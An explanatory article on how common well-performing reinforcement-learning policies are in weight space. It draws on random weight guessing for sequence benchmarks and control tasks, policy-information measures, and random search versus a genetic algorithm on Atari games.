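# How common good policies are in parameter space: evidence from random search, neuroevolution and weight-agnostic networks

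## Policies, parameters and what "common" means

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act for reward, a policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The rule is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights. Researchers normally find good weights by gradient training, which starts from random values and adjusts all the weights together, in many small steps, in the direction that should raise the reward.

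Several research groups have found competent policies without that procedure. Some drew weights at random and kept the best draw. Others mutated and selected weight vectors, or searched for a wiring that works when every connection has the same weight. If a random draw can play a game tolerably, good policies seem to be fairly common among the possible weight settings. How common they are depends on what one counts and on the distribution from which the weights are drawn.

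CartPole, a standard test problem, is a simple example. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the policy must keep it upright by pushing the cart left or right. At each time step the policy receives four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed) and picks one of the two pushes. The smallest network for this task connects the four inputs directly to two outputs, one for each push, so it has eight weights. The policy picks the push with the larger output. Each run, called an episode, ends when the pole tips too far or after 200 steps. Every step earns a reward of 1, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so here it is at most 200. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, count the task as solved at an average return of 195, a threshold they took from public leader boards.

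A policy's return has to be averaged over many episodes, because episodes start from random positions and a poor policy can do well in one by luck. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, ran 10,000 random policies on simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. In the one-link arm tasks with graded rewards, some single episodes came close to the maximum return, probably because the arm happened to start near its target, but no policy's average return came close.

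### The hit rate

Write θ for a weight vector, J(θ) for its expected return over the random starts, s for the score threshold and μ for the sampling distribution, the probability distribution from which the weights come. The hit rate is then

p(s) = Pr[ J(θ) ≥ s ], with θ drawn from μ.

Oller and colleagues similarly measure the hardness of a task by "the probability mass in the weight space that corresponds to acceptable solutions". The hit rate cannot increase as the threshold s rises, so it is meaningful only when the threshold is stated. Experimenters cannot observe J(θ) directly, so they estimate it by averaging over a finite number of episodes (20 per network for Oller and colleagues), and some policies land on the wrong side of the threshold by chance.

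### Why volume needs a distribution

Without μ, the share of parameter space that good policies fill is a poor measure of how common they are. A weight can be any real number, so the space has infinite volume, and a good region of finite volume would be a zero share of it. Limiting the space to a box can give a nonzero share, but that share depends on the size of the box.

How common good policies are depends on the distribution the weights are sampled from, even when the task and the set of good policies stay the same. Suppose a policy has one weight, w, and performs well exactly when w is between 2 and 3. Sampling w from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a good policy about 2.1% of the time. The rate rises to 9.4% with a standard deviation of 3 and falls to 0.4% with 100. With 0.1, a plausible scale for the starting weights of a large network, good policies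 would be too rare to ever see in practice.

The good region can also have infinite volume. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* for networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass a positive input on unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Their theorem concerns the region around a minimum of a training loss, but the argument carries over to returns. Multiplying every first-layer weight by a positive number α and dividing every second-layer weight by α leaves the function a network computes unchanged. Applying this rescaling to a small box of weight vectors that all perform well therefore gives another box that performs equally well. The new box's volume is α^(n₁ − n₂) times the original, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers. If n₁ and n₂ differ, a suitable α makes the volume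 arbitrarily large. If they are equal, the volume stays the same, but large enough steps in α give infinitely many boxes that do not overlap, so their total volume is still infinite.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, ran into the same problem. Some pixels in their set of handwritten digits were never used, so the weights attached to them could take any value without effect, and the region of equivalent networks extended to infinity. They therefore measured each region by the chance that one draw from the network's initialization distribution would land in it. This chance, the region's probability mass, is always finite because the whole space has mass 1.

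A uniform distribution over weights is not neutral, because what counts as uniform depends on the choice of coordinates. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compares a network's weights to coordinates in geometry. One can pick a random point in a disc by drawing its horizontal and vertical positions uniformly and discarding points that fall outside, or by drawing its angle and distance from the centre uniformly. Both methods are uniform in their own coordinates, but the second crowds the points towards the middle. Weights are likewise just one set of coordinates for the functions a network can compute.

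How much the choice of μ matters in practice depends on the network. Teney and colleagues found that random ReLU networks computed simple functions at every weight scale they tried, whereas networks with tanh units (which squash their input into the range from −1 to 1) computed far more complex functions when the weights were larger. Oller and colleagues also used tanh in their controllers, but they report nearly the same results for uniform and Gaussian weights, and no need to tune the scale. In their smallest CartPole network, the scale has no effect because multiplying all eight weights by the same positive number does not change which output is larger, so the policy stays the same. Other networks can be sensitive to μ, so a hit rate should be reported with both its μ and its architecture.

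### From weights to behaviour

For a fixed architecture, the parameter-function map takes each weight vector θ to the function f_θ that the network computes with those weights. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) named this map in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Many weight vectors can map to the same function.

A network with two weights is enough to see this. It receives one number x, say how far a pole leans to the right, passes it through one hidden ReLU and outputs w₂ · max(0, w₁x). The weight pairs (1, 6), (2, 3) and (6, 1) all compute 6 · max(0, x), as does every other pair of positive weights whose product is 6. Now let the policy push right when the output is above zero and left otherwise. Only the signs of the weights matter any more, and all the pairs in the plane collapse into three behaviours:

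- If both weights are positive, the policy pushes right exactly when the pole leans right.
- If w₁ is negative and w₂ positive, it pushes right exactly when the pole leans left.
- If w₂ is negative, the output never rises above zero and the policy always pushes left.

If both weights are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, these behaviours have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. These probabilities form the prior over policies, the distribution over behaviours that μ induces through the parameter-function map before any selection by reward. The constant push has half the probability because more weight pairs produce it. If pushing towards the lean is the only behaviour that clears the threshold, the hit rate is 25%. Shifting the mean of both weights from 0 to 1 raises the hit rate to about 71%, again with no change in the task.

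The prior probability of a function is the total probability that μ assigns to the weight vectors that compute it, and the hit rate p(s) is the sum of the prior probabilities of all policies that reach s. A high hit rate can therefore mean that many different behaviours are good enough or that a single good behaviour has a very high prior probability, and p(s) alone is not enough to tell which.

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated such a prior by drawing weights at random and counting how often each function appeared. Their network had seven binary inputs and one binary output, small enough for the same function to recur. Changing the distribution of the weights had very little effect on their curve of probability by rank. Counting is harder for a continuous controller, because every draw may give a different function. It is also partly irrelevant for policies, because two networks that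 differ only on observations that never occur will produce the same episodes.

In Bayesian statistics, a "prior" is a distribution held before seeing the evidence. Gradient training does not necessarily use the distribution at initialization this way. According to *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), the prior at initialization should inform the results of stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, to the extent that the method approximates Bayesian inference.

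### The arithmetic of rare hits

If draws from a fixed μ are independent, the average number of draws up to and including the first hit is 1/p. All N draws miss with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p is 3%, roughly the rate at which Oller and colleagues' eight-weight networks solved CartPole, the first success takes about 33 draws on average. The chance of at least one success within 33 draws is only 63%, and raising it to 95% takes 99 draws.

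Very small probabilities are easier to express in bits. If a hit has probability p, its rarity is −log₂ p bits, the number of fair coin tosses that would all have to come up heads to be equally unlikely. A 3% hit rate is about 5 bits, and each further bit halves the rate.

| Hit rate p | Average draws to first hit | Draws for a 95% chance | Rarity in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 11 | 2.0 |
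| 3% | 33 | 99 | 5.1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | 10.0 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 19.9 |

Scherlis and Belrose estimated the chance that a random initialization would produce a near copy of Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, at one in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits. They caution that they do not know how close their estimates are to the truth. The figure covers only the region around one particular weight vector in which the outputs hardly change. It leaves out every other network that would perform equally well, so it is narrower than a hit rate and does not measure how rare good language models are.

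If N draws produce no hits, the hit rate p may still be above zero, but it is probably below about 3/N. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, found by setting (1 − p)^N to 5% and solving for p. Drug-safety analysts call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that did not occur in a trial, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. On the one-link robot arms of Nkhumise and colleagues, none of 10,000 policies averaged near the maximum, so by this rule the hit rate for near-maximal scores is below about 0.03%. This bound is specific to their network, which has two hidden layers of 32 units, and to standard normal weights. A gradient-based algorithm solved the same arms easily, so a low hit rate does not show that a task is hard to learn.

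Many experiments report only the best score among N draws. That score roughly estimates the level that a fraction 1/N of all draws would exceed, so the best of 10,000 marks about the top 0.01%. The estimate is very noisy because it rests on one policy. With 95% probability, the true fraction above the best score lies between about 0.025/N and 3.7/N, a nearly 150-fold range. Oller and colleagues also report the 99.9th percentile, which is less noisy because ten of their 10,000 networks lie above it.

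Choosing the draw with the highest measured score introduces bias as well as noise. That draw is likely to be one whose test episodes went well, so its score will tend to overstate its expected return. Testing it again on new episodes corrects for this. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) reports such a retest, over 200 new episodes, of a policy that random search had found for an Atari video game.

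### Three procedures under one name

This arithmetic assumes blind random search, in which every draw comes independently from the same μ and the experimenter keeps the best. The literature also uses "random search" for methods that adjust their distribution as they go. Oller and colleagues object to this usage because such methods learn, and they propose the term "randomized search" instead.

In blind search, k hits in N draws give the estimate k/N for p, for that μ, architecture and threshold. Such and colleagues drew networks from their initialization function in this way and concluded that many good Atari policies lie in or near the region that the function covers. This conclusion, like any hit rate from a blind search, applies only to the region and distribution sampled.

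Adaptive random search uses the scores of random perturbations to move to a better point, and perturbs again from there. Evolution strategies do this by shifting the centre of a cloud of perturbed weights towards the better scorers. Genetic algorithms, such as the one that Such and colleagues compared with blind search on roughly the same budget, copy the best weight vectors into the next generation with random noise added. A success shows that a chain of improvements leads from the starting weights to a good policy, but we learn almost nothing from it about p beyond the fact that good policies exist.

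Good policies can be rare in parameter space and still be easy to find by search. For example, a policy with 20 weights might work only if every weight has the right sign. Choosing the signs at random would succeed about once in a million tries. But if a score counts the correct signs, a search that flips one sign at a time and keeps each flip that raises the score needs 21 evaluations, because the score shows whether each flip was right.

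Nkhumise and colleagues describe the difference in terms of an "effective search area", which is fixed by the choice of μ in blind search but moves during training. They suggest drawing random weights around the current ones at intervals during training, computing how much information each batch of weights carries about the returns, and averaging the results to measure task difficulty. The same draws could also give a separate measure, the hit rate for any chosen threshold, but it would be local because μ would be centred on weights that training has already changed.

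Architecture search draws the weights at random and changes the wiring, which changes the parameter-function map. The two-weight network above pushed towards the lean in 25% of draws. Removing the hidden unit, so that the output is simply w · x, raises this to 50%, because no weights now produce a constant push. A success here shows that p is high for the architecture the search selected, but not whether it is high for an ordinary one. The search also moves part of the rarity from the weights to the choice of architecture. If an experimenter had to try a million wirings to find one that works with nearly any weights, good policies were not common in the space as a whole, and measuring how common they were would require a distribution over architectures as well as weights. The definitions allow for that. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021), which builds a measure of task difficulty on random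 policies, notes that its prior can range over different network architectures.

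## Guessing the weights of small controllers

Researchers first used blind random search over network weights to test benchmarks. In the 1990s several groups were working on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time and feed their activity back into themselves. Gradient training did poorly when the decisive element came early in a long sequence, because the error signal shrinks exponentially as it passes back through the time steps. *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1996) called the usual test problems "trivial" in a section heading and reported that randomly guessed weights solved them faster than the methods proposed for them.

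### Sequence benchmarks

In *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999) guessed weights for each of these problems. They drew every weight uniformly between −100 and 100, tested the network on 100 training sequences of 500 to 600 elements, and repeated this with new weights until a network classified all 100 correctly. These networks classify sequences instead of choosing actions, so they are not policies, but the average number of networks drawn still estimates 1/p, where p is the probability that a random network succeeds.

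In the easiest task, a single unit with only three adjustable parameters had to remember which of two classes a sequence belonged to. Guessing took 6 draws on average, compared with 1,600 trials for earlier methods. Almost any values with the right signs solved the task, and three parameters have only eight sign combinations.

The parity task, which asks whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, was harder. A network with one hidden unit needed 2,906 draws on average and a network with ten needed 2,797. That difference is negligible, since some of these averages rest on as few as ten runs, so the extra weights did not make solutions rarer here. Removing the ten units' connections to themselves cut the average to 250 draws, which means this small change in wiring made solutions about eleven times as common. Adding noise to the inputs raised the average for one hidden unit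 to 41,400.

Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio concluded that solutions to many of these benchmarks are "dense in weight space", and that such problems are not convincing benchmarks for the architecture being tested. (Work on pretrained language models returned to this conclusion in 2026.) They argued that guessing succeeds where the exact values of the weights hardly matter. They also warned that drawing weights between −0.1 and 0.1 may give quite different results from drawing them between −5 and 5. They said they would never use guessing in a realistic application, which needs either many weights or precise ones.

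### Five control tasks

Oller and colleagues applied the procedure to policies for five control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test environments. The tasks were CartPole, Pendulum, Acrobot, MountainCar and MountainCarContinuous. In Pendulum, the policy swings a hanging rod up and holds it there, and in Acrobot it swings the tip of a two-link arm above a given height. In both MountainCar tasks, a car too weak to drive straight up a hill has to rock back and forth to gain speed. The standard version allows three possible pushes, while MountainCarContinuous allows a continuous range of forces.

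The experiment used three networks for each task: one with no hidden layer, one with a hidden layer of four units, and one with two such layers. These networks have between 2 and 52 weights. For each network, 10,000 weight vectors were drawn from a standard normal distribution. A second run of the experiment added bias units, which add an adjustable constant to each unit's input.

The table gives the best average return over all three architectures and the hit rate derived from it. The last column counts trained policies for comparison. *Policy Information Capacity* lists average scores on the same tasks for 23 training set-ups, each a standard algorithm with particular settings.

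| Task | Solved score | Best draw, no bias | Best draw, with bias | Hit rate at the solved score | Trained set-ups that reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200 | 200 | over 3% (no hidden layer) | 19 of 23 |
| MountainCarContinuous | 90 | 96.1 | 74.2 | 1 to 10 in 10,000 (two hidden layers, no bias) | 1 of 23 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −120.2 | −136.3 | below 3 in 10,000 | 5 of 23 |
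| Acrobot | −60 | −75.6 | −72.8 | below 3 in 10,000 | 0 of 23 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 | −797.0 | below 3 in 10,000 | 8 of 23 |

Oller and colleagues call CartPole trivial. The number of networks falls steadily as the score rises, then jumps in the top bin, which covers scores from 195 to 200. The jump is probably there because episodes stop at 200 steps, so a policy that could balance the pole for an hour scores the same as one that lasts only 200 steps.

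On MountainCarContinuous, the 99.9th percentile score for networks with two hidden layers and no bias was 73.5. Ten of the 10,000 networks scored above that, and the best averaged 96.1, so between one and ten reached 90. Allowing for sampling error, p could be anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 500. The best network reached the goal in all 20 episodes. Success gives 100 points, minus a little for each push, and a failed episode scores at most zero, so a single failure would have kept the average at 95 or less. The other five designs for this task (counting bias as part of the design) had no hits.

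There were none for MountainCar, Acrobot or Pendulum with any of the six designs. The rule of three puts each p below about 3 in 10,000, and each task's average p across the six designs below about 1 in 20,000.

Oller and colleagues claim more in their discussion, where they write that simple or even linear networks can solve both versions of MountainCar. On the standard version, their best network without a hidden layer averaged −120.2, about ten steps short of the solved score. They count scores close to the threshold as meaningful, which may cover this case but can't cover MountainCarContinuous, where the best such network averaged zero against a threshold of 90.

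The thresholds are demanding. None of the 23 trained set-ups reached the Acrobot threshold, an average of −60. If the threshold were −81.5, all six designs would have a hit rate of about 1 in 1,000 or more. A score of −81.5 is respectable for an untrained network, since the eight set-ups that used deep Q-learning, a standard gradient-based method, averaged between −170 and −382.

As on the robot arms, training could succeed despite a low hit rate. No draw came near the solved score on Pendulum, but eight training set-ups reached it. On MountainCarContinuous only one did, and 16 of the 23 averaged zero, the score for standing still. Until the car first reaches the goal, pushing only lowers the reward, so an algorithm that follows the reward can learn to stop pushing. Blind search avoids this problem because its draws are independent. The sequence benchmarks also had plentiful solutions that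 gradient training struggled to reach. Longer training or other settings might change the counts in the last column.

Oller and colleagues also sorted the networks by average return and took a smooth curve as a sign that gradual learning should work in principle. They describe MountainCarContinuous, among other tasks, this way, although they also note that most of its networks sit in a large local optimum. Sorted scores from i.i.d. samples cannot show whether gradual learning would work, because sorting discards each network's position in weight space. Two networks with neighbouring ranks may be far apart, with only bad policies between them.

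### What bias units change

Adding bias units made good policies rarer on most tasks. For networks with two hidden layers, the 99.9th percentile score on MountainCarContinuous dropped from 73.5 to zero. On the standard MountainCar, the score at that percentile was between −144 and −149 for every architecture without bias units, and −200 with them. A car that never reaches the goal scores −200.

Adding bias units gave good policies a smaller share of the sampling distribution but removed none of them, since setting the biases to zero gives back the original network. The share probably fell because a standard normal bias adds a constant of typical size 1, whatever the policy observes. The car's speed in these tasks never exceeds 0.07, so the constant easily outweighs it and the car pushes the same way all the time.

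Oller and colleagues call the effect systematic across all five tasks, apart from negligible fluctuations. Acrobot fits this description poorly, since its best score was higher with bias units for all three architectures and the 99.9th percentiles barely changed.

### Why scale drops out for linear policies

If a linear policy picks the largest output, as the eight-weight CartPole network does, rescaling all its weights together leaves its choices unchanged, so all weight vectors on a ray from the origin give the same policy. Only the direction u = θ/|θ| counts, and u is a point on the unit sphere. The density of the standard normal distribution depends only on the length of θ, so it favours no direction and u is uniform on the sphere. This gives

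p(s) = (area of the part of the sphere where J(u) ≥ s) / (area of the whole sphere).

Any standard deviation gives the same p, as does any other distribution whose density depends only on the length of the weight vector. The problem of infinite volume also disappears, since a sphere has finite area. Uniform draws from a cube favour the directions of its corners and can give a somewhat different p, but the size of the cube still has no effect. The argument also holds for networks with bias units if the bias weights are rescaled with the rest.

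Having only two outputs reduces the sphere's dimension further. In the CartPole network, let w₁ and w₂ be the vectors of four weights leading to the two outputs, and x the vector of four observations. Because tanh is an increasing function, the policy picks the first push when (w₁ − w₂) · x is positive, so only the difference w₁ − w₂ matters. Its four components are independent normal numbers with equal variance, so its direction is uniform on the unit sphere in four dimensions. If the good directions formed a single round cap covering 3% of that sphere, the cap would extend about 30 degrees from its centre, so the weights would not need to be very precise.

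The scale of the weights does matter when the output sets the size of a force, as in MountainCarContinuous. The car can get up the hill by pushing hard in whatever direction it is already moving, and a network with no hidden layer can do this if its weight on velocity is large and its weight on position is small. But the car's speed never exceeds 0.07, so even a weight of 4, which is very rare in a standard normal draw, produces less than a third of the maximum force. This is probably why none of 10,000 draws scored above zero, even though the network has only two weights. Drawing the weights from a wider distribution might well have produced some that did.

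### Policy information capacity

A hit rate reduces the scores to a count above a threshold. *Policy Information Capacity* proposes two measures that use more of the distribution. The first, which gives the paper its title (PIC for short), is the mutual information between the weights and the return R of an episode:

PIC = H(R) − E[ H(R | θ) ], averaged over θ drawn from μ.

H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is. PIC is high when returns vary widely between policies but little between episodes of the same policy. The idea is that reward is easier to maximize if the weights control it.

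The second measure, policy-optimal information capacity (POIC), replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable O for optimal behaviour. An episode with return r counts as optimal with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where r_max is the maximum return and η is a constant chosen to maximise POIC. POIC is H(O) − E[ H(O | θ) ].

POIC is closely related to the hit rate. Suppose that optimality were decided by a hard threshold, and that each policy either always or never reached it. The second term would be zero, which leaves

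POIC = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A hit rate of 3% gives 0.13, and 3 in 10,000 gives 0.003. The formula has the same value for p and 1 − p, so a task that 97% of random policies solve gets the same difficulty score as one that 3% solve. A task that every policy solves scores zero, like an impossible one. This is a flaw in a measure of difficulty, but it matters little on benchmarks where most random policies fail.

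The paper tests both measures on 13 tasks, including simulated walking robots. For each task, it combines results from 56 variants of architecture, weight distribution and bias, with 1,000 weight vectors drawn per variant and 1,000 episodes run per vector. It then compares these results with the average normalized score of a range of trained algorithms. POIC had a correlation of 0.81 with that score, and PIC had one of −0.30. The average return of the random policies was almost useless as a predictor, with a correlation of 0.14. But that average reflects the typical random policy, so its low correlation is weak evidence about hit rates, which depend on the few best policies.

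According to the paper, the biggest limitation of both measures is that they depend on μ. In a toy task with three weights, evolution strategies learned faster from a starting distribution centred on 0, where POIC was high, than from distributions centred on −3, −4 or −5, where it was low.

Nkhumise and colleagues checked the two measures on their robot arms, whose order of difficulty was known. The arms were a 1-metre one-link arm, a 1.65-metre one-link arm, and a two-link arm with a total length of 1.65 metres. Rewards were either graded by distance to the target or sparse, with a penalty at every step until the arm was within 5 centimetres of the target. A gradient-based algorithm learned fastest on the 1-metre arm and slowest on the two-link arm, as expected.

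With graded rewards, PIC ranked the arms in the reverse order, at 4.20 for the two-link arm and 4.01 for the short one. POIC rated the two-link arm as easier with sparse rewards than with graded ones, although the algorithm needed an additional technique to solve the sparse version. Other weight distributions and architectures did not change these results. Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that random draws mostly sample poor policies when good ones are rare. Plots of the random scores, in the style of Oller and colleagues, did match expectations but did not separate the two one-link arms.

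The way PIC is estimated may be part of the problem. The experimenters sorted returns into 100,000 bins but ran only 500 episodes per policy, and the estimated entropy of 500 returns cannot exceed ln 500, or about 6.2, however much the returns vary. The original experiments used 1,000 episodes, which put the limit at 6.9. The second term of PIC is the average of these entropies across policies, and on Pendulum it was 6.8, so close to the limit that it largely reflects the number of episodes.

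### Counting policies without weights

In a task with finitely many states and actions, one can in principle count policies directly. *Bad-Policy Density* (Abel, Allen and colleagues, 2021) defines its measure as the share of deterministic policies whose value is at or below a threshold. One minus this share is the hit rate when every policy is equally likely to be drawn, regardless of how many weight vectors produce it.

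The two ways of counting can give very different results. Suppose an agent starts at the left end of a corridor of ten cells, similar to the chains that Abel and colleagues studied. It chooses left or right in each cell and earns a reward only for choosing right in the last one. Of the 1,024 policies, only the one that goes right in every cell earns the reward, a hit rate of about 0.1%. Suppose instead that a network with one weight w receives the cell's number, from 1 to 10, and goes right when w times that number is positive. Any positive w then succeeds, so the hit rate on the same task is 50% when w is drawn from a standard normal distribution.

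Exact counting is also impractical in general. Counting optimal policies is easy once the best actions are known: multiply the numbers of optimal actions in each state. But Abel and colleagues prove that computing the share of policies below an arbitrary threshold is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method. Random sampling can estimate the share to within a fixed margin, but this helps little when the share of good policies is smaller than that margin.

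### Rare solutions and larger networks

The same limit applies to guessing weights. This method estimates p directly, without a training algorithm that could affect the result, but the number of draws needed grows as 1/p. On Acrobot, testing 10,000 networks without a hidden layer took Oller and colleagues about four hours on a 32-core machine. Showing that p is below one in a billion would take three billion draws without a hit, or about 137 years on the same machine.

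Results from small networks also don't reliably show how p changes with size. On MountainCarContinuous, only the largest of the bias-free networks produced a hit. But on one of Schmidhuber and colleagues' language-recognition tasks, guessing took 1,511 draws with three hidden units and 17,953 with a differently wired network of ten. They expected guessing to fail on networks with many weights unless solutions were unusually common. Oller and colleagues also saw large networks as an apparent limit, and for Atari games they planned to separate image processing from a small controller. Such and colleagues, however, had already guessed the weights of whole image-processing networks.

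## Random search and a genetic algorithm on Atari games

In 2017, Such and colleagues guessed the weights of whole image-processing networks to play Atari 2600 games, which were then the standard test of deep reinforcement learning. Researchers run these games in the Arcade Learning Environment, a platform built around an emulator of the console. The policy receives the screen's pixels and chooses a joystick action. The Deep Q-Network (DQN), a gradient-based method, had become famous two years earlier for reaching human-level scores on many of the games with a single algorithm.

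Such and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a simple genetic algorithm could train networks as large as DQN's. They also ran random search to check that the genetic algorithm outperformed random sampling. On some games, random search alone outscored well-known training methods.

### The network and the two searches

Their network has the same architecture as DQN's. Its input is the current screen and three earlier ones, which together show how things are moving. Three convolutional layers slide small filters across these images, a layer of 512 units combines the results, and the output layer has one unit per action. All hidden units are ReLUs. The network has over 4 million weights. Fewer than 80,000 are in the filters, and nearly all the others lead into the 512 units.

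The sampling distribution μ is a common initialization for such networks. All biases are zero, and every other weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/N_in, where N_in is the number of connections entering the unit. The standard deviation is therefore 1/16 in the first layer of filters, where N_in is 256, and about 0.011 in the 512-unit layer, where N_in is nearly 8,000.

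For random search, Such and colleagues drew networks from μ until these had played about 1 billion frames, and kept the best. The genetic algorithm had the same budget and started from 1,000 draws from the same μ. Each generation then went as follows:

1. Every network plays one full episode of at most 20,000 frames.
2. The ten highest scorers play 30 more episodes each. The one with the best average, called the elite, passes unchanged into the next generation.
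3. The 20 highest scorers become parents. To fill each remaining place, the algorithm picks one of them at random and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.002 to all its weights.

The algorithm does not use crossover, the mixing of two parents' weights that many genetic algorithms use. Such and colleagues chose the algorithm's settings by trying 36 combinations on six of the games. Every network in the first generation is an unselected draw from μ, so that generation's scores are also evidence about the hit rate.

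### Scores on thirteen games

The table compares both searches with DQN, evolution strategies (ES) and A3C, a gradient-based method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly. DQN trained on 200 million frames and the others on 1 billion. Higher scores are better, including on Skiing, where all scores are negative.

| Game | Random search | Genetic algorithm | DQN | ES | A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
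| Amidar | 143 | 263 | 978 | 112 | 264 |
| Assault | 649 | 714 | 4,280 | 1,674 | 5,475 |
| Asterix | 1,197 | 1,850 | 4,359 | 1,440 | 22,140 |
| Asteroids | 1,307 | 1,661 | 1,365 | 1,562 | 4,475 |
| Atlantis | 26,371 | 76,273 | 279,987 | 1,267,410 | 911,091 |
| Enduro | 36 | 60 | 729 | 95 | −82 |
| Frostbite | 1,164 | 4,536 | 797 | 370 | 191 |
| Gravitar | 431 | 476 | 473 | 805 | 304 |
| Kangaroo | 1,099 | 3,790 | 7,259 | 11,200 | 94 |
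| Seaquest | 503 | 798 | 5,861 | 1,390 | 2,355 |
| Skiing | −7,679 | −6,502 | −13,062 | −15,443 | −10,911 |
| Venture | 488 | 969 | 163 | 760 | 23 |
| Zaxxon | 2,538 | 6,180 | 5,363 | 6,380 | 24,622 |

Random search outscored DQN on three games (Frostbite, Skiing and Venture), ES on three (Amidar, Frostbite and Skiing) and A3C on six (Enduro, Frostbite, Gravitar, Kangaroo, Skiing and Venture). It did badly on the other games, with less than a tenth of DQN's score on Seaquest and less than a sixth on Assault. A3C scored 18 times as much as random search on Asterix.

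Such and colleagues picked nine of the 13 games because ES had done especially well or badly on them. They took the other four (Assault, Asterix, Asteroids and Atlantis) from the platform's list in alphabetical order. The 13 games are therefore not a random sample, and "three out of 13" is weak evidence about Atari games as a whole. On the four games chosen alphabetically, random search scored below all three of the other methods.

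The genetic algorithm outscored random search on all 13 games, and the difference was statistically significant on nine. Its score was about 10% higher on Assault and Gravitar, where the gap was smallest, and almost four times as high on Frostbite, where it was largest. With six times as many frames, the genetic algorithm's scores rose on every game.

After g generations, the mutations to a weight add up to noise with a standard deviation of about 0.002 × √g. This passes 0.011, the typical size of a starting weight in the 512-unit layer, after about 30 generations. The runs were longer than that, so the final networks were more than slight adjustments of a good initial random network. As with any adaptive search, their scores are weak evidence about the hit rate under μ.

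### How rare the best networks were

Such and colleagues do not state how many networks the random search tried, but the frame budget implies a minimum. One billion frames divided by the cap of 20,000 per episode gives 50,000 episodes, if both figures count frames in the same way. Atari agents usually choose an action only on every fourth frame. If the cap counts only those frames, an episode can last 80,000 frames of the game and the minimum falls to 12,500. By the best-of-N estimate, the winning networks would be in about the top 1/12,500 to 1/50,000 of μ, or 14 to 16 bits.

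The true number of draws was probably higher, because many episodes end before the cap. The genetic algorithm used 6 billion frames in 348 to 1,834 generations, depending on the game and the run, so one billion frames covered roughly 58 to 306 generations of 1,000 networks. If random networks played episodes of similar length, each run of random search included about 58,000 to 306,000 networks, and its best network was roughly one in 2^16 to 2^18 (16 to 18 bits). Estimates based on the median runs are about 100,000 draws for Venture, 170,000 for Frostbite and 206,000 for Skiing.

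The first generation gives a hit rate for a lower threshold, DQN's final score. On Skiing and Venture, the genetic algorithm's median score over five runs was above this threshold after one generation, so at least three of the five runs must have found a network better than DQN among their first 1,000 draws. This suggests a hit rate of roughly 1 in 1,000 (about 10 bits) or more, though five runs are too few to rule out 1 in 6,000.

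On Venture, around 1 in 1,000 randomly sampled networks reach DQN's score of 163, and around 1 in 100,000 reach 488, random search's best score. On Skiing, about 1 in 1,000 reach −13,062 and about 1 in 200,000 reach −7,679.

Such and colleagues report that the genetic algorithm passed A3C in the first generation on Enduro, Frostbite, Kangaroo, Skiing and Venture. It passed DQN in the third generation on Frostbite, the fifth on Asteroids, the eleventh on Gravitar and the twenty-ninth on Zaxxon.

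### Near the origin

Such and colleagues infer from the early successes that "many high-quality policies exist near the origin", or more precisely, in or near the region where μ generates policies. Distance from the origin is probably irrelevant here, although the phrase "near the origin" suggests that good policies have small weights.

As with the linear CartPole network, multiplying all the weights by the same positive number would not change which output is largest, because the hidden units are ReLUs and the biases are zero. If the policy takes the action with the largest output, weights ten times as large would have given the same hit rate. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that, among networks with zero biases and independent Gaussian weights, a small share plays some games better than DQN did, and that share is large enough for random search to find.

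The zero biases may have helped, since random biases made good policies rarer on most of Oller and colleagues' control tasks. Such and colleagues did not try random biases, so the size of any effect on Atari is unknown.

The convolutional layers may matter more. A filter responds the same way to a shape wherever it appears on the screen, even if the filter's weights are random, so a moving object produces a moving pattern of activity in the input to the 512 units. A network with separate weights for every pixel would have this regularity only by luck. Convolution plausibly raises the hit rate for this reason, but testing that would require random search on an architecture without filters, which Such and colleagues did not do.

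### The Frostbite policy and the deterministic emulator

The most impressive random network played Frostbite. In this game the player jumps across rows of moving icebergs to build an igloo, avoids enemies, and earns a large reward for entering the finished igloo. Over its first two lives, the network completed a series of 17 actions in which it made three trips down four rows and back up. Once the igloo was complete, it went straight inside. It then did the same on a harder level, where it also gathered food for bonus points.

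The network scored 3,620 points in this episode and took less than an hour to find, while DQN averaged 797 after seven to ten days of training. Random search's score in the table is 1,164, so this network was exceptional for random search and probably rarer than the one in 170,000, or about 17 bits, that the number of draws implies.

Luck could produce such a sequence. If each of the 17 actions were a coin toss between jumping up and jumping down, any given sequence would come up about once in 131,072 attempts, and the search probably tried more networks than that. The real odds also depend on timing and on how many other sequences would work, but one good episode is weak evidence that a network reacts sensibly to the screen.

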